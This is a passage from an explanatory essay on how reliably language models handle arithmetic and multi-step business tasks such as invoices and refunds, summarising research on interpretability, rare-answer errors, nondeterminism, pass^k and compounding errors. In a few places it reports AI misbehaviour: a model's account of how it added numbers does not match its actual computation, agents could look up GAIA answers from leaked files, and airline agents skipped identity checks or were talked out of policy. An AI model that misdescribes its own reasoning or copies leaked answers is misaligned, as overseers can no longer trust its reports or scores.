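When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The features active when it gave the answer were the same as before, with no sign of that procedure. They explain that the model learns to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's later explanation of a figure as a record of how the model reached it.

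The 6 + 9 feature is also active outside plain sums, such as when the model predicts the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so predicting the next token can involve real arithmetic.

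The feature also activates on a table of a company's monthly revenue and costs. Costs are exactly 30% of revenue in the first three rows, then $30 and $60 below that in the next two. If the writer meant to keep the share constant, two of the amounts are wrong, and pretraining on the table would reward a network for reproducing the errors.

This is a detailed account of one small, older model. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of what the network was doing.

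### When the right answer is an unlikely string

The miscounted list was one example of a wider effect. McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models trained on internet text would be more accurate when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of 2023, on eleven tasks, including sorting, multiplication and simple ciphers.

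Researchers took 100 sentences from a news site to vary how probable the answer was. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second set. The model then had to recover sentences from each set, for example by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet. The rule is equally easy to apply to all three sets. They also compared common and rare versions of the same task.

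| GPT-4's task | What varied | More common case | Less common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a 13-place cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the task | 42% | 23% |

With a 12-place cipher, which is much rarer online, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent English, and a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt it. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. A firm's own commission formula is more like the second calculation.

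Bayes' rule explains why commonness matters:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the question, and the second is how common the answer is in general. Suppose a model's reading of a list of letters favours a count of 29 over 30 by three to two, but 30 is three times as common in text. The weights are 3 × 1 = 3 for 29 and 2 × 3 = 6 for 30, so the model answers 30 with a probability of two-thirds. If it had read the list perfectly, 30 would have had zero weight, however common it was. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should follow this pattern, not that the network carries out the calculation.

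They also don't claim that models can't do these tasks. Most of their prompts asked only for the answer, and they expected scores to rise if the models wrote out their reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The gap between common and rare versions returned when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model also still did worse when the correct answer was improbable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more reasoning for the improbable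 ones.

### Learning a shortcut instead of a plan

During pretraining, the network always sees the document's own earlier words when it predicts the next one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this can teach the network to rely on the part of the answer already given instead of working the answer out. They also argue that on some tasks the model never learns to predict the next token well, whereas the familiar objection that small errors add up over a long answer assumes that it has.

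Their test resembles a railway hub with several unbranched lines running out from it. The model receives a shuffled list of pairs of neighbouring stations, along with the names of the hub and the last station on one line. It has to write the route from the hub to that last station. A person could start at the far end and trace the line back. During training, however, the model is always given the correct previous station, so it can look up the next one in the list. This shortcut works for every station except the first one after the hub, where the model has to choose a line.

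The shortcut leaves the network only one signal to learn that choice from, which is whether the first station was right. From that signal, it has to discover the whole chain of backward steps. If there are five steps and ten ways to carry out each, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations, and a nearly correct one gets no credit.

Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 examples to train two sizes of transformer, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, a model with a different design. The models fitted the training data but did no better than guessing on new maps of the same shape, with about 20% accuracy when there were five lines. When the researchers put a model on a random line, it nearly always followed that line correctly to the wrong destination. Training the models to write the route backwards from the destination largely solved the problem.

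The experiment also shows that networks easily learn to copy from a list in their input. Copying an account number from an invoice is more like following a line than choosing which one to follow, but stating a total before writing the steps that lead to it is more like choosing.

### Replies and other ways to train

Later work has shown that next-token models can sometimes solve this task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary next-token models to predict the map as well as the route. With up to 50 million examples, most reached nearly perfect accuracy, though some of the larger maps remained unsolved. The paper lists *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) among earlier work that had found the task solvable.

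In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), a partial reply to the original paper, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models to memorise a single map of up to 50,000 stations. The models then chose the first station on routes they had never seen with up to 100% accuracy. They still failed when the map was in the prompt, which is where an office's figures usually are.

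Lindsey and colleagues also found direct evidence of planning in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Next-token training can therefore produce planning, but it doesn't do so reliably, and it takes a lot of compute.

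One proposed alternative is to train a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, so that it can't rely on the one just before. According to *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), developers have used this mainly to make models generate text faster, and quality has improved mostly in programming. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that training a model on the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy on a map with five lines, where both next-token and multi-token training failed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), training a model to predict its own next internal state solved nearly all the maps, while several multi-token methods made models worse at predicting the next token.

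Diffusion language models don't generate text from left to right. *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a model such as LLaDA starts with a fully masked text and first fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence. On the railway task, Trainin and colleagues found that diffusion models needed far fewer examples than next-token models because they filled in the route backwards from the destination. The researchers call this an efficient shortcut rather than better planning. Accuracy also fell when the model filled in more stations at once. On routes of 20 stations, accuracy per station was above 99% with one or two at a time, 76% with four and 36% with eight.

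Google derived DiffusionGemma, a full-size diffusion model, from the next-token model Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma beat Gemma 4 on Sudoku and a number puzzle but did much worse at trip planning, largely because its answers didn't fit the required format. The models differed in training as well as in the order in which they write text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of diffusion. None of these results shows that another training method would make a model better at ordinary bookkeeping sums.

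### A limit on writing from left to right

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, October 2026) is a theoretical study of left-to-right programs, which choose each token from the tokens already written, with little or no private memory between steps. It identifies some texts that no efficient program of this kind can produce. Suppose the task is to write a large random number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can pick the primes first, multiply them and print the product in front. A left-to-right program has to print the product first and then factor it, and no fast method is known for factoring large enough numbers.

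Better training can't remove this limit, because it applies even to a writer designed with full knowledge of the task. Private memory helps, but a writer with k bits of memory can do no more than a memoryless writer about 2ᵏ times as large. A writer that can insert tokens anywhere avoids the factoring problem by writing the factors first and then inserting their product before them.

The result relies on the standard assumption in cryptography that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Adding a column of figures that is already in the prompt is not one of those calculations, so the result does not imply that ordinary accounting is difficult. The result also covers only models that must produce the final text directly. It does not cover a reasoning model that finds the factors in its working and then writes a separate answer, or an agent that runs a program.

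### What written working repairs

Writing out the steps helps because it replaces one difficult prediction with several easy ones. A model that writes out a long addition digit by digit only has to get small sums right, and it can use each result in the next step. On the railway task, tracing the route back in writing would make the first station easy to choose.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, measured what happens when a model answers without writing out its steps. In December 2024 they gave GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, English texts to encode and decode with simple ciphers. One prompt allowed any form of reply, and the other asked for only the result.

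| Places each letter moves | Result only | Any form of reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 82% |
| 6 | 11% | 40% |
| 9 | 4% | 34% |

With the freer prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions when decoding but not when encoding. Even with the substitutions written out, it decoded familiar text more accurately. In the three-place cipher, it decoded every text made of English words but only 28% of those made of nonsense words. Correct substitutions also did not guarantee a correct answer. When the researchers asked for a table of substitutions as well as the answer, all the usable tables were correct, yet the model got only 2% of English texts right in the nine-place cipher.

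Reasoning models have since reduced such errors considerably, as the o1-preview results showed, and the 2026 models are far stronger. On everyday questions, recent models score close to or above ordinary people. Claude Fable scores 81.9% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, against 83.7% for a group of nine people, and the benchmark's organisers have crossed out their statement that people still beat every model. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked people and models about simple causes and effects, such as what happens to soup on a table when someone turns on the stove. People got 71% right, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Small changes of wording led both people and models into errors, so people are sensitive to familiar patterns too.

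Neither test measures arithmetic or counting, so the scores don't show whether a current model adds invoices correctly 99% or 99.99% of the time. The 2024 study of o1-preview suggests avoiding this uncertainty by giving exact steps to a component that makes no probabilistic judgments, such as one that runs Python code. Like a calculator, such a component is as accurate with 29 as with 30.

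## Why the same request can succeed once and fail the next time

Unlike a calculator, a language model can total the same invoice correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon, even if nobody has changed the model or the instructions. Developers cause some of this variation on purpose through sampling, which means the model picks each token partly at random. The way computers round numbers also causes some, and rewording the request can change the answer too.

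### Random draws and rounding

When the software samples the refund amount in the earlier example at temperature 1, two customers who send identical questions get different amounts 54% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers can still differ between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms, which can change between runs. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

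Other people's requests change the order of the additions. A company that runs a model on its servers processes several users' requests together in a batch, and batches are larger when the service is busy. The fastest routines for the network's calculations split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding differs too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the changing batch size is the main cause of the varying results. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, which the lab considered a real effect but not the main cause. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the lab's finding that ordinary processors have the same problem as graphics chips.

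The company sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model with public weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. When its engineers replaced the routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Most services don't do this because the fixed order is slower, as msuiche describes in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

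Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. If the model gives "45" a probability of 0.99, no rounding error will replace it with "42". But a long answer contains many near-ties, mostly between equally good wordings, and once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the answer from different text. A reasoning model that starts its working with a different phrase may then set up the calculation differently. Fixed routines would let an auditor reproduce a payment decision, but they would not make answers more accurate.

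### The same request in other words

Customers rarely word a request the same way. One writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". The network receives a different list of tokens for each and calculates different probabilities. Training on many phrasings brings the answers closer together, but nothing in the design guarantees that two requests with the same meaning get the same answer.

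To measure how rewording a task affects an agent's accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task in their study. They divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means that rewording did not lower accuracy. On the study's online leaderboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the four agents with the highest overall reliability have rewording scores between 0.84 and 0.90. At those scores, an agent that completes 80% of the original tasks would complete 67% to 72% of the reworded ones.

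Technical faults affected the same four agents much less. The researchers injected faults such as failed logins and failed tool calls with a probability of 20%, and the agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. This is probably because a failed connection produces an error message, so the agent can try again, whereas an agent that misreads a request gets no such message and carries on with the wrong task.

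### Right at least once, or right every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.02⁴, or 99.99998%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%. Pass@4 is useful when somebody can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can by running tests on code. Pass^4 matters to a shop whose agent handles the same kind of refund every day and pays out on its first attempt.

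A small failure rate also produces many errors in a large batch. A model that processes 99.5% of invoices correctly gets about 50 wrong in a batch of 10,000. If the errors were independent, like coin tosses, the count would nearly always fall between 30 and 70, and an office could plan for it.

Real errors aren't independent, because every run uses the same network and the same invoice. A smudged total or an unusual layout that causes an error once will probably cause one again. The table compares two models that both succeed 98% of the time on average.

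| How the failures fall | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% chance of success on every task | 99.99998% | 92.2% |
| Always right on 98% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 98% | 98% |

Most real models fall between these extremes, so the simple formula overstates how much retrying helps and understates how often a model is right every time. When many errors share a cause, the number of errors also varies more from month to month. If a large supplier changes its invoice template, a model that made 50 errors in one batch could make 300 in the next.

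### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that applies pass^k to easy questions. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

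The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family. The models worked without web search or code.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family at least once. Under the strict measure, however, they passed an average of 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fifth with 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

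The errors in these results are far from independent. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The actual average is 85.8%, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families. A model that miscounts the mugs once is likely to miscount them again, or to miscount the cups in the next variation.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) attributes 31% of the wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This weakness matters much more for an office that feeds a model photographed receipts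 than for one whose invoices arrive as structured data.

The 85.8% figure is a poor guide to how often these models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers selected questions that models had already answered wrongly. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate seed four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. A seed also had to be simple to explain, easy for people to relate to, and so easy that a failure would look absurd. Keeping only seeds that had produced an error builds some inconsistency into the test. This bias is probably smaller for the leading models in the results, which are newer than the five used for selection.

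Human raters also made mistakes. At least three of four answered each seed correctly, but they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. That average doesn't show how a person would do over 16 answers, because people's mistakes cluster too. The exam shows that a model with a nearly perfect score on a single try can still fail one family in seven when it has to be right every time, but it doesn't establish that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions.

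### Agents that repeat a whole task

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks that require a series of actions, running each model five times on every task under the same conditions. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings, handles cancellations and issues refunds. The study's first draft covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15.

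The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and the outcomes still varied. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats in the agents' tools, which did little harm to most models' performance. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

The consistency score described earlier is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. With five attempts at each task, the score can take only three values.

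| Successes in five attempts | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The score falls steeply after the first disagreement, so it mainly reflects how many tasks have the same outcome in every run. In the draft, it reflected only that, because of a mistake in the formula. The formula divided an estimate of the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. For five pass-or-fail attempts with success rate p, the estimate was p(1 − p) × 5/4 and the maximum was p(1 − p). Whenever the attempts disagreed, the ratio was therefore 5/4 and the score was −1/4, which the program replaced with 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded twice. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the researchers corrected it.

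The correction makes the results look better. *New Paper*, an essay on the draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. Scores on the current leaderboard run from 0.55 to 0.87, partly because of the new formula and partly because of newer models. The new formula also produces slightly inflated scores when there are so few attempts. A task on which an agent has an even chance of success should score 0, but five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result by luck, so such a task scores 0.2 on average.

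Outcome consistency does not measure success, because an agent that always fails gets the maximum score. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistency, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. A buyer would need to see both accuracy and consistency.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model varies more between runs because it has more ways to solve a problem. Agents also tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. This hardly matters for a writing assistant, but an auditor reviewing refunds needs the agent to have verified the customer's identity before issuing each one.

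### Does the agent know when it has failed?

If an agent's confidence scores showed which of its results were doubtful, a clerk could check only those. This requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence for successes than for failures, as well as calibration. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which results to check.

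Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping tasks by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its tasks that succeeded. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. A score of 1 means the success has the higher confidence in every pair, and random confidence figures would score 0.5.

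Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, gets 10 wrong, and marks each refund "sure" or "doubtful". It marks 6 of the 10 wrong refunds and 9 of the 90 right ones as doubtful. Counting ties as half, its discrimination is 0.75, the highest score on the leaderboard. A clerk who checks the 15 doubtful refunds finds 6 errors, and the other 4 reach customers. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has a discrimination of only 0.54. At that level, a clerk who checked 15 doubtful refunds would find only about 2 of the 10 errors, hardly more than by checking 15 at random.

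Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A threshold for answering, like the earlier one for payments, depends on both calibration and discrimination. A developer can correct poor calibration by adjusting the confidence figures, such as by reading every "90%" as 80%, but no adjustment helps if the model reports the same confidence for right and wrong results.

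Errors in a benchmark can distort these measurements. Other researchers had found problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong official answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Almost every agent was better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on the original set. An agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

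### Wrong refunds and newer models

On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues also looked for unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks and agents that let customers talk them out of company policy. The newest models broke the rules least often, and serious violations were rare. The researchers attribute the wrong amounts to the difficulty of precise numerical reasoning, which fits the evidence that exact answers are harder for models than fluent ones. Another language model judged the transcripts, so the individual counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

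The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton, all four continued the earlier trend, improving noticeably in accuracy but much less in reliability. Reliability rose a little on the customer-service tasks, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The leaderboard does not yet include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is untested on them.

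While preparing these runs, the team found that agents could sometimes look up the answers to GAIA tasks. A file in the agent's directory contained the answers, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were available on the web. The team fixed all three problems. Earlier GAIA results may therefore overstate agents' abilities, so comparisons over time are less certain.

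The small number of airline tasks is a more serious limitation. Each agent attempts 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 attempts. Even if all 130 succeeded and were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, the study is closer to a test of 26 items, which raises that upper bound to about 11%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 independent attempts without an error. The study is large enough to show that agents with similar accuracy differ in how they fail, but too small to show that any of them is reliable enough to handle payments.

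Rabanser and colleagues list other limits of their study. They ran each benchmark with only one surrounding program, and a different one might have made the agents more consistent. Their choice of twelve measures is also partly subjective, although they chose them before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice.

### Failures that nobody can foresee

Two models can each process 99.5% of 10,000 invoices correctly and leave an office with very different amounts of work. Suppose all 50 of the first model's errors are on invoices from one supplier, which sent 60 that month and lists its discounts in an unusual way. Once the office notices the pattern, a clerk can process those 60 by hand in an hour, at a minute each. The second model's 50 errors are on invoices that have nothing in common, so the clerk has to check all 10,000 to find them. That takes about 167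 hours and removes most of the reason for using the model.

The first model is better only because the office knows about its weakness. Until someone notices a repeated error, it can do more harm than an intermittent one, because running the invoice again gives the same wrong amount and nothing seems out of place. An intermittent error shows up when two runs disagree, which software can check for.

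Rabanser and colleagues partly agree that predicting failures will stop mattering once models are accurate enough. They think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures became acceptable. For batches of 10,000 invoices, that means between about ten errors per batch and one error in every ten batches. The researchers doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

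They also note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This expectation is a judgment, not a measurement, and it predates the current models. If each such step took about as long as the last, agents would still reach 99.999%, but later than a straight line suggests.

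Neither study tested ordinary invoices, so an office has to measure the model's failure rate on its own. It could take several hundred past invoices with known correct amounts and run each one five times, changing the wording of the instructions in some runs. Amounts that change between runs would show how much the model varies, and those that are wrong every time would show its fixed weaknesses. If the errors share a supplier, a currency or a page layout, the office can send those invoices to a clerk. If they have nothing in common, the office can rely only on the model's average accuracy, and several hundred invoices are far too few to show that it is 99.9%.

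## How errors build up over long tasks

Closing a month's accounts can take hundreds of steps, many of which build on earlier ones. If an agent records a payment wrongly, every later balance may be wrong too. According to a well-known argument, models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at such work because a small chance of error at each token compounds.

### The argument from multiplication

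Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made this argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that spoils the answer. The chance that a text of n tokens contains no such mistake is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example of how errors build up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time.

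The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on three unstated assumptions: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and nothing written later corrects them. The 1% error rate is also only an example. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of working for each answer and gets 90% of its answers right, the same formula gives an error rate of about one token in 95,000.

Extra tokens often make answers better, as they did when GPT-4o wrote out its steps in the earlier cipher test. Under LeCun's formula, a longer answer can only be less accurate, so at least one of the formula's premises must be false.

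### Tokens that matter more than others

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the premise that all tokens are equally risky. In a letter about a refund, the amount and the word "not" depend on facts from much earlier in the text, while most of the other words follow from grammar and the last few words. The researchers call the first kind key tokens and give them a separate error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

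Here k is the number of key tokens, e₁ is their error rate, and e₂ is the much lower error rate for the other tokens. The researchers expect e₂ to approach zero as the text grows. They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context.

That percentage alone doesn't refute LeCun's argument. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, the chance of a correct text still shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, though about 11 times more slowly. The reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The table shows how much this matters, assuming 90 key tokens in the first 1,000, a 1% error rate for each and no errors in other tokens.

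| Growth in the number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the slower kinds of growth are realistic, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of important decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one test.

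The hypothesis fits essays better than accounts. Ten times as many invoices contain ten times as many amounts, so the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, as in the first row. An error on one invoice needn't affect the others, but a closing balance is right only if every amount in it is right or the errors cancel out.

### Can later text undo an error?

In July 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gave a more careful version of the pessimistic argument. An answer counts as acceptable if it is close enough to the right one by some measure of distance. Suppose that at every step there is a probability of at least ε that the next token, on its own, takes the answer outside the tolerance. Then for an answer of L tokens,

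P(acceptable) ≤ exp(−εL)

For 100 tokens with ε at 1%, the limit is 37%, the same as LeCun's figure. Majumdar allows for harmless variation by letting a paraphrase count as zero distance from the right answer. Errors also needn't be independent, and earlier ones can make later ones more likely.

The proof assumes, however, that adding text never brings an answer closer to the right one. Suppose a model writes that a refund is $42, then corrects a discount it subtracted twice and writes $45. If distance is measured by comparing the whole text with a perfect text, the first amount still counts as an error. If only the final amount is compared, the distance drops to zero after the correction, and the assumption is false. Reasoning models regularly make such corrections, as the DeepSeek-R1 experiment showed.

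The assumption that an error can't be corrected later is much more realistic for actions than for tokens. Once an agent has paid $42, it can't undo the payment by writing more tokens. If it owed $45, it can send another $3, but if it paid $450 by mistake, it has to ask the customer to return the difference. For an agent that handles money, it makes more sense to multiply the success probabilities of irreversible actions than those of tokens. If each of 100 payments has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all 100 are right about 90% of the time, however much the agent writes in between.

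Majumdar also proves that errors build up more slowly if a perfect checker replaces faulty text before the model continues. Such checking is more practical for program code, where many mistakes show up close to where they occur, than for a poem, whose quality depends on the whole.

### Keeping a running total

These arguments depend on what happens to accuracy at each step, which researchers can measure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same premises as LeCun and calculate how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls to s:

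H = ln s / ln p

where p is the accuracy per step. With p at 99%, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With p at 99.9%, it can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look minor on a test of short questions, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Multiplication therefore also magnifies small improvements.

To test whether accuracy per step is constant, the researchers designed a task similar to keeping a running balance. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each message then names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the total so far and reply with the new total. The model needs no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so the task tests only whether it can carry out the steps.

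Sinha and colleagues gave this task to seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had them reply without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 messages, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would take 69 messages to reach that failure rate.

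Accuracy per step fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the model was making new mistakes more often, in addition to the errors already in its total.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at the 100th message. When all the earlier totals were right, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But the models made more new mistakes when the history contained more wrong totals, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

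Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, is probably a direct result of next-token prediction. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the pattern of a document, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a few examples of the format they want. Making the models larger reduced the harm from long conversations but not from earlier errors.

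Written reasoning removed the effect in this task. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each reply, their accuracy at the 100th message stayed about the same even if every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct results may have weakened the models' habit of continuing the text as it stands. As a second explanation, they suggest that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier messages, and the models worked on each new message without referring back to their old answers.

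Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 9,750 steps. These models are from 2025, and today's are stronger.

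Asking models to check their own work helped much less. The researchers told them to verify their previous total at each message and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before continuing. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their steps when prompted to, improved at first. But the checks made the conversation so long that these models soon ran out of room for text, and their accuracy then fell more sharply than before. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

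Deleting all but the most recent messages worked better because it removed most of the old errors from the model's context. This is possible for a running total, where only the last balance matters. An agent that needs a supplier's discount terms from 200 messages earlier can't safely delete the older messages.

The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that a similar pattern accounted for roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because identifying the wrong step in a record is often a judgment call.

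### When extra text breaks a count

Agents also fill their conversations with search results, documents and repeated instructions. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) tested how such text affects a model's work on a 400-step ledger. For each record, the model had to write a line number, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model, without written reasoning.

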